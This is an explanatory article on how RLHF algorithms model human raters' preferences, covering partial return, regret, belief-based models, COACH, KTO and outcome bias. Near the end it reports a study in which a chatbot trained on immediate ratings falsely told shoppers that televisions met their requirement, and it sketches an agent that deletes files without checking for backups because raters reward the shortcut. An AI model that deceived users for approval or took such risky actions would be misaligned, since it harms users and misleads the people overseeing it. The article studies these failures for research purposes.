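Developers who assume partial return have to remove the ambiguity another way. They often give every episode the same length, and Knox and colleagues suggest this problem may be part of the reason. Knox and colleagues instead set the reward to zero for any time after the task ends and included clips that end early. Suppose one three-step clip reaches the destination on its first move and another keeps driving throughout. Adding $2 to every move now raises the first clip's total by $2 and the second's by $6, so the judgments change.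 When Knox and colleagues left clips that end early out of their human data, the policy learned with partial return did worse than driving at random, while the one learned with regret remained close to optimal.

The remedy adds the assumption that raters consider time after the end to be worth nothing. This assumption would be wrong if, for example, a rater thinks an early arrival frees the van for another delivery.

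### One-step segments and the discount factor

People often care less about a reward the later it comes. Reinforcement learning represents this with a *discount factor* $\gamma$, usually between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps in the future by $\gamma^t$. The choice of $\gamma$ can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can take $10 now and finish, or make one move that earns nothing and then another that earns $15. The second plan is better with $\gamma = 0.9$, which makes it worth $13.50, but worse with $\gamma = 0.5$, which makes it worth $7.50.

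A segment with only one step has no later rewards to discount, so a rater comparing single steps by partial return ranks the $15 step first, the $10 step second and the empty step last, whatever the discount factor $\gamma$. This ranking can't show whether waiting is worthwhile, even if the noise has exactly the right shape. Regret includes the future through $V^*$ and $Q^*$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, taking the $10 gives up $3.50 and waiting gives up nothing. With $\gamma = 0.5$, waiting gives up $2.50. The rater's preference between taking the $10 and waiting therefore shows which plan is better.

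Chatbot answers are usually one-step segments. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that developers then train the chatbot as if $\gamma$ were zero, which optimizes each answer as though the conversation ended there. They say this choice is unexplained for systems meant for long conversations. A clarifying question, for example, may be useless by itself but lead to a much better answer on the next turn.

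The regret model can justify the same procedure. If raters judge by regret, their opinion of the clarifying question already accounts for its later benefits. A chatbot that always picks the answer with the least regret then acts optimally over the whole conversation, and the developer needs no assumption about $\gamma$. The training code can stay the same because only the meaning of the learned score changes.

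### Learning from a limited number of judgments

Identifiability concerns what can be learned from unlimited data, so Knox and colleagues also compared the models on small sets of simulated judgments. They generated 100 random delivery maps and used each model's formula to simulate judgments of the same pairs of three-step segments. They then learned a reward function from each set of judgments, using the model that had produced it. With 30 judgments per map, regret led to near-optimal driving on 83 maps and partial return on 73. With 300 judgments, the numbers were 97 and 86.

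So regret has an advantage in practice as well as in the limit if raters follow it, which the simulation can't test. The simulation also suggests that partial return is often good enough on simple maps, though the proofs show that this isn't guaranteed.

### The cost of computing regret

An algorithm that assumes partial return only has to add up rewards. One that assumes regret also needs $V^*$, which depends on the reward function it is learning. Each time it adjusts that function, it would in principle have to recompute the best way to act.

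Knox and colleagues avoided this by assembling a collection of policies in advance. For each policy, they calculated what the van would encounter from each cell, such as how many moves it would make and how many coins it would pass. The algorithm could then quickly calculate what each policy would earn under any candidate reward function and take roughly the best result as its estimate of $V^*$. They left out policies that were optimal under the true reward function so that the collection would not reveal the answer.

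This approach is still slower than partial return, and it is hard to extend to tasks where no one can list in advance what matters. Knox and colleagues reply that the extra computing time may be worthwhile because the approach needs fewer human judgments. They add that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from demonstrations, began with the same computational burden, and researchers have made great progress in reducing it.

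Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to skip the reward function altogether. They used a form of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for varied behaviour, with a number $\alpha$ setting the size of the bonus. In that setting, the regret of an action is $-\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the best policy takes the action. Good actions are simply those that the best policy takes often. Replacing regret with this expression, and leaving out discounting, gives a preference model that contains only a policy:

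$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\alpha \sum_{\sigma_1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha \sum_{\sigma_2} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, and a candidate policy would take each of the two actions in the first clip with probability 0.5, and those in the second with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.25 for the first clip and 0.05 for the second, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or 83%. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit the raters' answers. Hejna and colleagues proved that, with unlimited regret-based judgments, this method would find the best policy. On simulated robot tasks with camera images as input, it performed as well as earlier methods that used reinforcement learning, and it ran 1.6 times faster.

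Their method considerably weakens the objection that regret takes too much computation, but it produces only a policy, with no separate reward function that a developer could reuse when the environment changes. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) has since applied the idea to language models, with a training method that scores each answer by its negative regret. Partial return is still simpler, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that much existing research builds on it.

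### Raters who don't know the best action

A more basic objection is that raters can't compare a decision with the best one if they don't know what it was. Knox and colleagues accept that their assumption is less plausible when raters have less expertise. They compare it to a common assumption in research on learning from demonstrations, that people can demonstrate nearly optimal behaviour. They also designed the delivery map so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find. Regret still predicted people's judgments better than partial return did.

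That result suggests the model can tolerate raters who are unsure of the best route. Raters who are confidently wrong are a harder problem. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, and therefore prefers to see the robot go left. An algorithm that has the correct map and assumes the person does too can explain this preference only by inferring that the person values something on the left. More judgments from the same person would only strengthen this mistaken inference.

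Partial return avoids this confusion by assuming that people's beliefs about the future don't affect their judgment, but that is hard to believe when someone is watching a car approach a wall. The objection to regret also grows more serious as AI systems improve because, as Marklund and Van Roy observe, people build these systems partly to get help with decisions they can't make well themselves.

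Assmus and colleagues add that the regret model requires raters to understand how the environment would respond to actions they have never seen. They think raters are more likely to estimate how the agent they are watching would continue. Someone who has just seen the van make two wrong turns may expect a third, even if a perfect driver could still turn around.

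## Scoring against an expectation

The regret model measures every clip against perfect driving. Other models make the score depend on what the rater expects to happen after the clip ends, how capable the rater expects the agent to be, or how good a result must be before it feels like a gain.

### What happens after the clip

The *change in expected return* compares a driver's prospects at the end of a clip with those at the start. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define it as the reward collected in the segment, plus the value of the end state, minus the value of the start state:

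$$\Delta(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0), \qquad P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\Delta(\sigma_1) - \Delta(\sigma_2)\big)$$

If every action has only one possible result, this is regret with the sign reversed, and the two models make the same predictions. Their predictions differ when results depend partly on chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a delivery map with tunnels. A van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random, and one exit has a sheep on it, which costs $50 and ends the trip.

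Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the van is in a cell worth $40 and the driver pays $1 to enter a tunnel. The van is equally likely to emerge in a cell worth $47 or hit the sheep, which costs $50. Entering the tunnel has an expected return of −1 + (47 − 50)/2 = −$2.50. That is $42.50 less than the cell was worth, so the regret is $42.50 whichever outcome occurs. The change in expected return is −1 + 47 − 40 = $6 if the van exits safely and −1 − 50 − 40 = −$91 if it hits the sheep. An ordinary correct move scores 0 under both models. A rater who judges by the change in expected return prefers the lucky gamble to the correct move, while one who judges by regret prefers the correct move. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the question is presented.

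Both formulas use $V^*$, so they assume that the rater knows the map and the best way to drive. Marklund and Van Roy replace it with the rater's own forecast, right or wrong. Their *bootstrapped return* is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n)$$

where $V(s_n)$ is whatever reward the rater expects after the clip. *Bootstrapped* is a term from reinforcement learning for completing a sum with an estimate of the rest.

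This formula leaves out the value of the start state, which makes no difference if both clips start in the same place. If they don't, the formula can explain why a rater would rather see the van arrive than make two correct moves in mid-trip, even though regret scores the two clips equally. With accurate forecasts, the bootstrapped return is $48 for the arrival and, if the other van starts ten moves away, −2 + 42 = $40 for the mid-trip clip. But the formula also raises a driver's score for starting close to the destination, which a rater trying to judge skill would ignore.

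*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* argues that forecasts matter for language models too, because people judge an intermediate step by imagining where it will lead.

### Separating goals from mistaken beliefs

With the forecast term, an algorithm can attribute a strange preference to a mistaken belief instead of a strange goal. In Marklund and Van Roy's treasure example, a person likes to see the robot go left because they wrongly think the grid wraps around. If the algorithm assumes bootstrapped return, it fits the rewards $r$ and the forecast $V$ together, and can attribute the appeal of the left edge to $V$. The developer then trains the robot on $r$ alone, using the correct map. In chess, the appeal of capturing the queen would likewise go into $V$.

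Comparing clips that end in the same cell shows most directly which function the attraction belongs in, because the forecast for that cell is the same for both clips and cancels out. If the person only wants the treasure, they will be indifferent between two equally long routes to the cell, even if one touches the left edge. If they valued something on the left, they would prefer the route that touches the left edge.

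Marklund and Van Roy assumed that some reward function ranks endless futures the way the person does. They also assumed that the person has a fixed idea of how the agent will act and how the world will respond, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the endless future they imagine following from it. This idea may be wrong, but in the imagined world the starting point must eventually stop mattering. From these assumptions, Marklund and Van Roy proved that some pair of functions $r$ and $V$ reproduces all the person's preferences between clips, and that in every such pair, $r$ ranks endless futures correctly.

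In the proof, the person's beliefs affect $r$ only by adding the same constant at every step. Such a constant can ruin a policy when trips vary in length, as in the van task, but it doesn't change the ranking of futures that never end.

Learning both functions can take a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom wrongly believed the robot could pass through the walls. The algorithm recovered the same rewards from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of the rewards. That is a lot for 25 cells, though the researchers had made the task harder by removing pairs of clips with the same ending. Learning was slower when the forecasts were large relative to the rewards, and faster when all clips ended in the same cell.

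The result also holds only if the mistake enters the score through the person's forecast of what follows the clip. If the person instead scores every move by its regret on the mistaken map, going left counts as a good move in itself, and an algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return will record it as rewarding. Marklund and Van Roy show that assuming partial return or regret doesn't solve this problem either.

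### What the agent can manage

A rater who forecasts what comes next must also forecast how well the agent will behave. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. Suppose both roads are one-way, a van earns $40 on the cliff road and $34 on the inland road, and a fall costs $600. If the van falls on a fraction $p$ of trips, the cliff road earns an average of 40 − 600$p$ dollars, which is less than the inland road earns once $p$ exceeds 1%. A rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer a clip of the van taking the cliff road. If the trained agent copies that choice but can't steer well enough to keep falls below 1%, it will earn less than it would have inland.

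Their *belief-based preference model* replaces the best policy with $\pi_b$, the policy that the rater expects the agent to follow after training. Leaving out discounting, it is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\alpha \sum_{\sigma_1} A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \sum_{\sigma_2} A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\Big), \qquad A^{\pi_b}(s,a) = Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) - V^{\pi_b}(s)$$

The *advantage* $A^{\pi_b}$ is how much better it is to take action $a$ now and then follow $\pi_b$ than to follow $\pi_b$ from the start. The number $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model. If the rater expects perfect behaviour, this is the regret model.

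Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally have accurate beliefs about the agent that training will produce, however imperfect it is. They also calculated how much a wrong belief can cost. Suppose the rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$. If this error makes a worse action look best, that action can be worse by at most $\delta$. At worst, the agent is always in that state and repeats the mistake at every step. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total loss is then at most

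$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of $2 costs at most $20. A tighter version of the bound accounts for how often the agent visits the state. If it spends 5% of its discounted time there, the same error costs at most $1. The proof assumes one-step clips, raters who make no random errors, and training that fits every preference and learns each state separately. A neural network generalizes between states, so one wrong belief could affect its behaviour in other states, and the bound would no longer apply.

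Dandekar and colleagues also simulated agents on a grid with cliffs, varying how often the agents moved at random. Raters who knew the true rate usually produced higher average returns, but not always. When the agent never moved at random, accurate raters produced an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for raters who expected half its moves to be random. When half the moves were random, accurate raters produced −7.4 and raters who expected none produced −8.5. But when 10% of the moves were random, raters who expected none produced 3.1, compared with 1.5 for accurate raters.

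### Changing what raters believe about a car

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their preferences, using data from 259 people who judged videos from a driving simulator. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group first watched the car obey the traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group saw neither video.

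Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. In each pair, the car drove legally along the same route for the same length of time, but in one video it drove faster, in a way that would be dangerous if done badly. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow driver in one video and stayed behind in the other. Participants said how strongly they preferred one video and how confident they were. The instructions said their answers would help improve a self-driving car, to encourage them to think about how a learning agent might behave.

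The researchers used two more pairs to check attention, showing normal driving beside a crash into a guardrail or a car running a red light. They excluded anyone who did not strongly prefer the normal driving with extreme confidence, which left 146 people, then removed eight at random to make three groups of 46. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extreme confidence.

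People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we drew one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crashes favoured cautious driving more would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. The control group did not differ significantly from the group that saw crashes (p = 0.229) or the group that saw good driving (p = 0.847).

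The researchers also asked participants which skills the car still needed, and had GPT-4 rate the written replies for safety from 1 to 10. Replies from people who had seen the crashes received lower ratings, which suggests the videos did change opinions of the car.

So a rater's opinion of the driver probably influences which clip they prefer. But the analysis leaves out nearly half the participants, and watching a crash may make people more cautious about driving in general. A video of some other car crashing would have helped separate the two explanations.

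The experiment also can't show that the belief-based formula is better than the bootstrapped return. When actions have deterministic results, the advantages in a clip add up to its reward plus $V^{\pi_b}(s_n)$ minus $V^{\pi_b}(s_0)$. If both clips start in the same state, the last term cancels in the comparison, leaving the bootstrapped return of a rater who expects the agent to follow $\pi_b$.

### Praise that fades

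Raters may also compare an action with what the agent currently tends to do. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) builds on this idea with COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that treats a person's feedback as the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ of an action over the agent's current policy $\pi$. In the belief-based model, the baseline is instead how the rater expects the agent to behave after training.

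Suppose a van that never slips takes the $40 road and the $34 road equally often. Its average is $37, so choosing the $40 road scores +3. Once it chooses that road 90% of the time, its average is $39.40 and the same choice scores only +0.6. When it always chooses the $40 road, that choice scores 0. A mediocre action's score can even go from positive to negative. Taking the $34 road scores +14 for a van that has always taken a $20 route, but −6 for one that has always taken the $40 road.

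MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. They told participants that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and showed it behaving accordingly for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the same route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 for punishment to 50 for reward.

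People who had seen a bad dog gave the first step of that third round an average of +9.8, those who had seen an alright dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen a good dog gave it −10.8. Only the bad-dog group's average differed significantly from the others. Fatigue can't explain why one group praised the same step that another punished, though it could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on.

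However, the scores don't fit the advantage formula exactly. A dog that repeats its usual alright behaviour has an advantage of about zero, yet it received the harshest average score. Perhaps people compared the dog with the goal as well as with its past behaviour, and lost patience when it didn't improve.

If an algorithm treats fading praise as a sign that an action is less valuable, the agent can unlearn good habits. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that assumes feedback doesn't depend on the agent's present behaviour. They used many rapid rewards to teach a robot to stay still near a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed. They then gave it a single reward, less than it had received before, and it drove off. COACH avoids this problem because any positive feedback strengthens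 an action. But *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can behave suboptimally even when people do give advantages as feedback, and proposes a variant that provably converges.

Fading is a bigger problem for ratings than for pairwise comparisons. When a rater compares two actions from the same state, the baseline $V^\pi(s)$ is the same for both and cancels out.

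### Gains and losses

In *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge an outcome $z$ as a gain or a loss relative to a *reference point* $z_0$:

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z-z_0)^{a} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -\lambda (z_0-z)^{a} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

In experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman found median values of $a = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. A gain of $10 then has a value of 7.6, and a loss of $10 has a value of −17.1. This greater sensitivity to losses is called *loss aversion*. According to the theory, people also give too much weight to rare, extreme outcomes.

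*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the theory to design Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a language model on thumbs up and thumbs down. For each answer, the algorithm calculates $r$, the logarithm of the ratio of the model's current probability of writing that answer to its probability when training began. This number replaces the dollar outcome. The value of the answer is $\lambda_D\,\text{logistic}(\beta(r - z_0))$ if it has a thumbs up and $\lambda_U\,\text{logistic}(\beta(z_0 - r))$ if it has a thumbs down, and training increases these values.

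The reference point $z_0$ represents the average of $r$ over everything the model might write. KTO estimates it by pairing requests with answers to other requests in the same batch. It computes this estimate from the language model's probabilities, without asking the raters what they expected.

KTO matched or outperformed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for training directly on pairs, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test on school mathematics problems, the KTO model solved 53.5% and the DPO model 40.0%. Removing the reference point reduced KTO's score to 49.5%.

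These results are evidence about a training algorithm, and only weak evidence about how raters think. In most of the experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues created the thumbs from pairwise comparisons, counting every winner as good and every loser as bad. The default settings also include no loss aversion, since $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1. After correcting for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, the researchers usually got the best results by weighting gains between 1 and 1.5 times as heavily as losses, whereas loss aversion would weight losses more. They suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, but that avoiding bad answers might matter more when the goal is to prevent toxic language.

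Later work gives another reason to separate the algorithm from the psychology. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes Binary Classifier Optimization, which learns from the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without using prospect theory. It trains a classifier to separate liked answers from disliked ones.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) added the distorted perception of probability that KTO had left out. With this change, models trained on existing answers followed instructions as well as models trained on their own fresh answers. But the researchers assumed that the distortion found with monetary gambles has the same shape for AI outputs, because measuring it over so many possible outputs was impractical. The method also worked in mathematics, where a program can check the answer and human perception seems irrelevant, so its success may have little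 to do with raters.

Prospect theory may be more useful when raters choose between gambles, such as robot routes with a small risk of collision. A learning algorithm that assumes people average over outcomes can account for an exaggerated fear of rare collisions only by overestimating how bad a collision is. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot moving among pedestrians and found that assuming prospect theory led to better choices when the simulated users followed it. When the users simply averaged, the theory's extra parameters made learning less efficient. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested the method with people.

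### One clip, five scores

Suppose a clip shows the van turning onto the cliff road and driving two moves safely, ending before the dangerous stretch. Depending on the account, the same clip can earn any of these scores:

| Account | What the rater expects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Change in expected return | A perfect driver could earn $40 from the start | (−2 + 42) − 40 = 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | The van will finish safely and earn another $42 | −2 + 42 = 40 |
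| Belief-based model | The trained driver would fall on 2% of cliff trips, and will take the inland road for $34 | (−2 + 30) − 34 = −6 |
| COACH | The driver would fall on 2% of cliff trips, and at present takes a detour worth $20 | (−2 + 30) − 20 = 8 |
| Prospect theory | The trip will earn $40, but such trips usually earn $45 | −2.25 × 5^0.88 = −9.3 |

The last score measures felt value instead of dollars, so its size isn't comparable with the others. The signs of all the scores are comparable except that of the bootstrapped return, which has no baseline to give its zero a meaning.

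An experimenter could tell the accounts apart by showing everyone this clip and changing one expectation at a time. If raters learn that training will cure the driver's slips, the belief-based score should rise from −6 to 0, but the change in expected return should stay the same because it already assumes perfect driving. The same information might also raise a bootstrapped forecast, so separating that account from the belief-based one would require clips with different starting points. Only the bootstrapped return includes credit for starting near the destination. If praise for the clip fades as the van's everyday driving improves, while the rater's opinion of its eventual ability stays the same, that would be evidence for COACH.

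Telling raters that such trips usually earn $35 instead of $45 should change the prospect-theory score from −9.3 to +4.1 and leave the other four scores unchanged. To see this, the experimenter would have to collect ratings rather than pairwise comparisons, because when two certain outcomes are compared, the one that earns more wins whatever the reference point. The experimenter would also have to keep the rest of the batch the same, since the clips a rater has just seen can set expectations too.

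## Judging a decision by how it turned out

The regret model gives a decision the same score whether or not the van hits a sheep. But people who judge other people's decisions often count the result, even when they know it was due to chance. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*.

Outcome bias is easy to confuse with *hindsight bias*, which distorts people's idea of what was foreseeable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a series of events had ended and asked what odds someone without that knowledge would have given. They overestimated the odds of whatever had happened. After a car crash, a rater with hindsight bias thinks the crash was likely all along and may blame the driver for missing the signs, while a rater with outcome bias can accept that it was unlikely and still mark the driver down. To isolate outcome bias, an experimenter has to tell people the odds.

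### Operations and roulette wheels

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Subjects were reminded to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision, and scored it from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average score was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of medical cases, success raised the score by an average of 0.70 points.

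This first experiment had only 20 subjects, all students, and each saw both versions of every case. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. The researchers asked the last eight subjects whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

The best replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), was much larger, with 692 people each given one version of the heart case. Participants had to correctly answer questions about the details, including the 8% death rate, before rating the decision. On average, they rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These effects are large relative to the spread of the ratings (Cohen's d = 1.10 and 0.77).

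Unlike the original students, most of these participants thought outcomes should count, so many of them were following a rule they believed in. But 44 people said outcomes should not count, and their ratings still averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. With so few people, the size of that gap is uncertain.

The heart case also appears in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, where the decision's average score was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. The two versions apparently also gave different death rates, 8% for the operation that succeeded and 2% for the one that failed. If so, the decision got the lower score even though the operation was safer. The evidence is weaker for moral judgments. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to confirm an earlier finding that chance results affect how ethical a decision seems.

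People may not fully believe the odds in a medical story, since a death might suggest to them that the physician overlooked something. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with monetary gambles, in which a fair roulette wheel decided the result and the person choosing knew nothing that the 40 subjects didn't. The effect of the outcome did not shrink when the odds were beyond dispute. On a scale from −30 to 30, winning added 9.9 points to the rating of a decision to gamble, while good results had added only 3.5 to 5 points to medical decisions in a separate experiment on the same scale.

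Even results that never happened affected the subjects' scores. In one case, a person chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Subjects gave the decision to take the $200 a score of 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although the person received $200 either way.

### The same gamble under three preference models

Suppose a risky action pays 11 or costs 10 at even odds, and a safe action pays 0. Either one ends the task. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice and the starting state is worth 0.5. The three models from the earlier sections score the possible segments as follows:

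| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action, wins | 11 | 11 − 0.5 = 10.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Safe action | 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Risky action, loses | −10 | −10 − 0.5 = −10.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

Partial return and change in expected return both rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last. Their scores differ only by a constant, so they predict the same choice probabilities, and no number of judgments about this gamble could distinguish them. The win and the loss have the same regret, which is lower than the safe action's, so they tie for first place under that model. A Boltzmann rater who judged by regret would prefer the losing gamble to the safe action 62% of the time, while one who judged by either of the other models would almost never prefer it.

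An outcome-biased rater therefore looks like a follower of the first two models and violates the third. It takes very little bias to produce this pattern. Knox and colleagues isolate the part of a result that is due to chance, which is the difference between what an action led to and what it was worth on average. With that term, the change in expected return splits into two parts:

$$\Delta(\sigma) = -\text{regret}(\sigma) + \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{luck}}$$

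A rater who ignores luck follows the regret model, and one who counts it in full follows the change in expected return. If a rater counts only 5% of the luck, the losing gamble scores −0.525 and the safe action −0.5, so the rater wrongly ranks the safe action higher. A slight bias does the most damage when decisions are close in quality but have very different possible results.

Baron and Hershey's subjects seem to have been somewhere in between. When the choice was between a certain $100 and an even chance of $200, they scored a winning gamble 3.0, a losing gamble −8.9, and taking the $100 at least 12.4. Partial return would put the $200 win above the certain $100, so these subjects can't have been judging by money alone. They evidently disliked the decision to gamble and then adjusted the score for the outcome. None of the three models can explain the effect of results that never happened,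 because each gives the safe action a single score.

Pairwise comparisons in settings where chance affects the outcome have not settled whether people judge a decision by how it turned out. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked ten people simply which path they preferred on a map with tunnels, the change in expected return matched 67.8% of the choices and regret matched 65.9%.

### When a result is evidence

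The argument against counting results has three premises: a decision can only be as good as the information available when someone made it, the rater has all of that information, and chance alone determined what happened next. If all three hold, the rater learns nothing new about the decision from the result and should not change the score.

Baron and Hershey accept that the second premise often fails outside the laboratory. A rater who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. Suppose half of an AI system's programs are careful and work on first use 95% of the time, and the other half are careless and work 60% of the time. A rater who can't read code should start with a 50% chance that a program is careful, then raise it to 61% if the program works or lower it to 11% if it fails. A programmer who has already read the code and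 found it careful should not change that judgment after either result.

The third premise fails if skill affects the result after the decision. Some of Baron and Hershey's pilot subjects defended their ratings by pointing to the surgeon's skill. Baron and Hershey therefore specified in a later experiment that the physician who made the decision did not perform the operation, but the bias remained.

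Few people would reject the first premise outright, but it applies only to judgments of decision quality. Blame and punishment may reasonably depend on the harm done, partly because the harm is often the best available evidence of how negligent someone was. A few subjects treated luck as a personal quality. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

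So results should count only to the extent that they reveal something the rater didn't know. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey found people counting them in the wrong direction. They asked 111 students to imagine a partner choosing between two decks of cards, with a red card winning $20 for both of them. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In two versions, the partner tried the mystery deck and then switched to the half-red one, after a loss in one version and a win in the other. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck has many black cards, while a red card makes that deck look better. Yet of the students whose partner won, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and one became less willing. Of those whose partner lost, three became more willing and 12 less.

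Whether this is a problem for training depends on how the algorithm interprets the judgments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that partial-return judgments can show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while regret judgments show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Both facts are useful. A developer who wants to know how good each result is can use a rater who looks only at results, as long as the algorithm estimates the odds from other data. But that rater's judgments are misleading if the algorithm treats them as evaluations of the decisions.

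### Code, advice and shortcuts

A program may contain a bug that appears only on 29 February. For a rater who doesn't read code, seeing the program run in June is some evidence that it's good, because many bad programs fail immediately. But a rater who has found the bug should give the program no credit for running in June. Similarly, if a chatbot advises someone to put all their savings into one company and the share price doubles, the gain doesn't make the advice prudent.

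The danger is greatest with an AI agent that takes a risky shortcut. Suppose an agent clears disk space without checking for a backup. In 49 cases out of 50 this saves ten minutes, but in the other it destroys work that takes 1,000 minutes to redo, so on average the shortcut loses 10.2 minutes. Raters who compare it with the careful method and judge by the result will still prefer the shortcut 49 times out of 50, and the one vote against it counts the same however large the loss. If the reward model's input includes the agent's commands but not what happened afterwards, fitting the Boltzmann model to those votes scores the shortcut 3.9 points above the careful method.

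These examples hold only if people judge AI systems as they judge physicians and gamblers. No study appears to have directly tested whether raters of AI outputs show outcome bias. Such a test would have to keep the output and the known odds the same and vary only the outcome.

The closest evidence is about trust in a simpler machine. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people pick which of two pictures they had seen before. An automated aid then recommended an answer, the participants made a final choice, and they learned whether it was correct. After each of 40 rounds they rated their trust in the aid. When the aid made a mistake, trust fell further if the final answer was wrong too. That looks like outcome bias, since the aid had made the same kind of error either way. But the final answer was wrong only when participants chose to follow the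 bad recommendation, and those who did may have trusted the aid more to begin with, and so had more trust to lose.

### Feedback after the consequences

Most raters of chatbot answers have the opposite problem, because they never see the consequences. They have to score an answer by the results they expect from it, and the answer itself can raise those expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such scores teaches a chatbot to make people optimistic. They propose *hindsight simulation*, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they score the answer. The answer may affect what the user decides, but it can't change the facts that determine how the decision turns out.

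The researchers tested this with an imaginary shop where the chatbot could see every product's features and the customer could not. They trained one version of the chatbot on judgments made right after the conversation and another on judgments made after a simulated purchase. A larger language model played both the customers and the judges. In one example, the first version falsely said two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, while the second said none did.

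Then 200 people each used one of the two versions. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item.

| Training feedback | First rating | Rating after consequences | Actual benefit | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
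| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The benefit score was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The two chatbots received almost identical first ratings but clearly different second ratings, so a developer who collected only the first would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

This doesn't contradict the research on outcome bias. The televisions' resolution wasn't a matter of luck. Only the chatbot had the product list when it gave the advice, so the outcome showed customers what information it had. In Baron and Hershey's terms, results ought to count when the decision-maker had information that the people judging the decision lacked.

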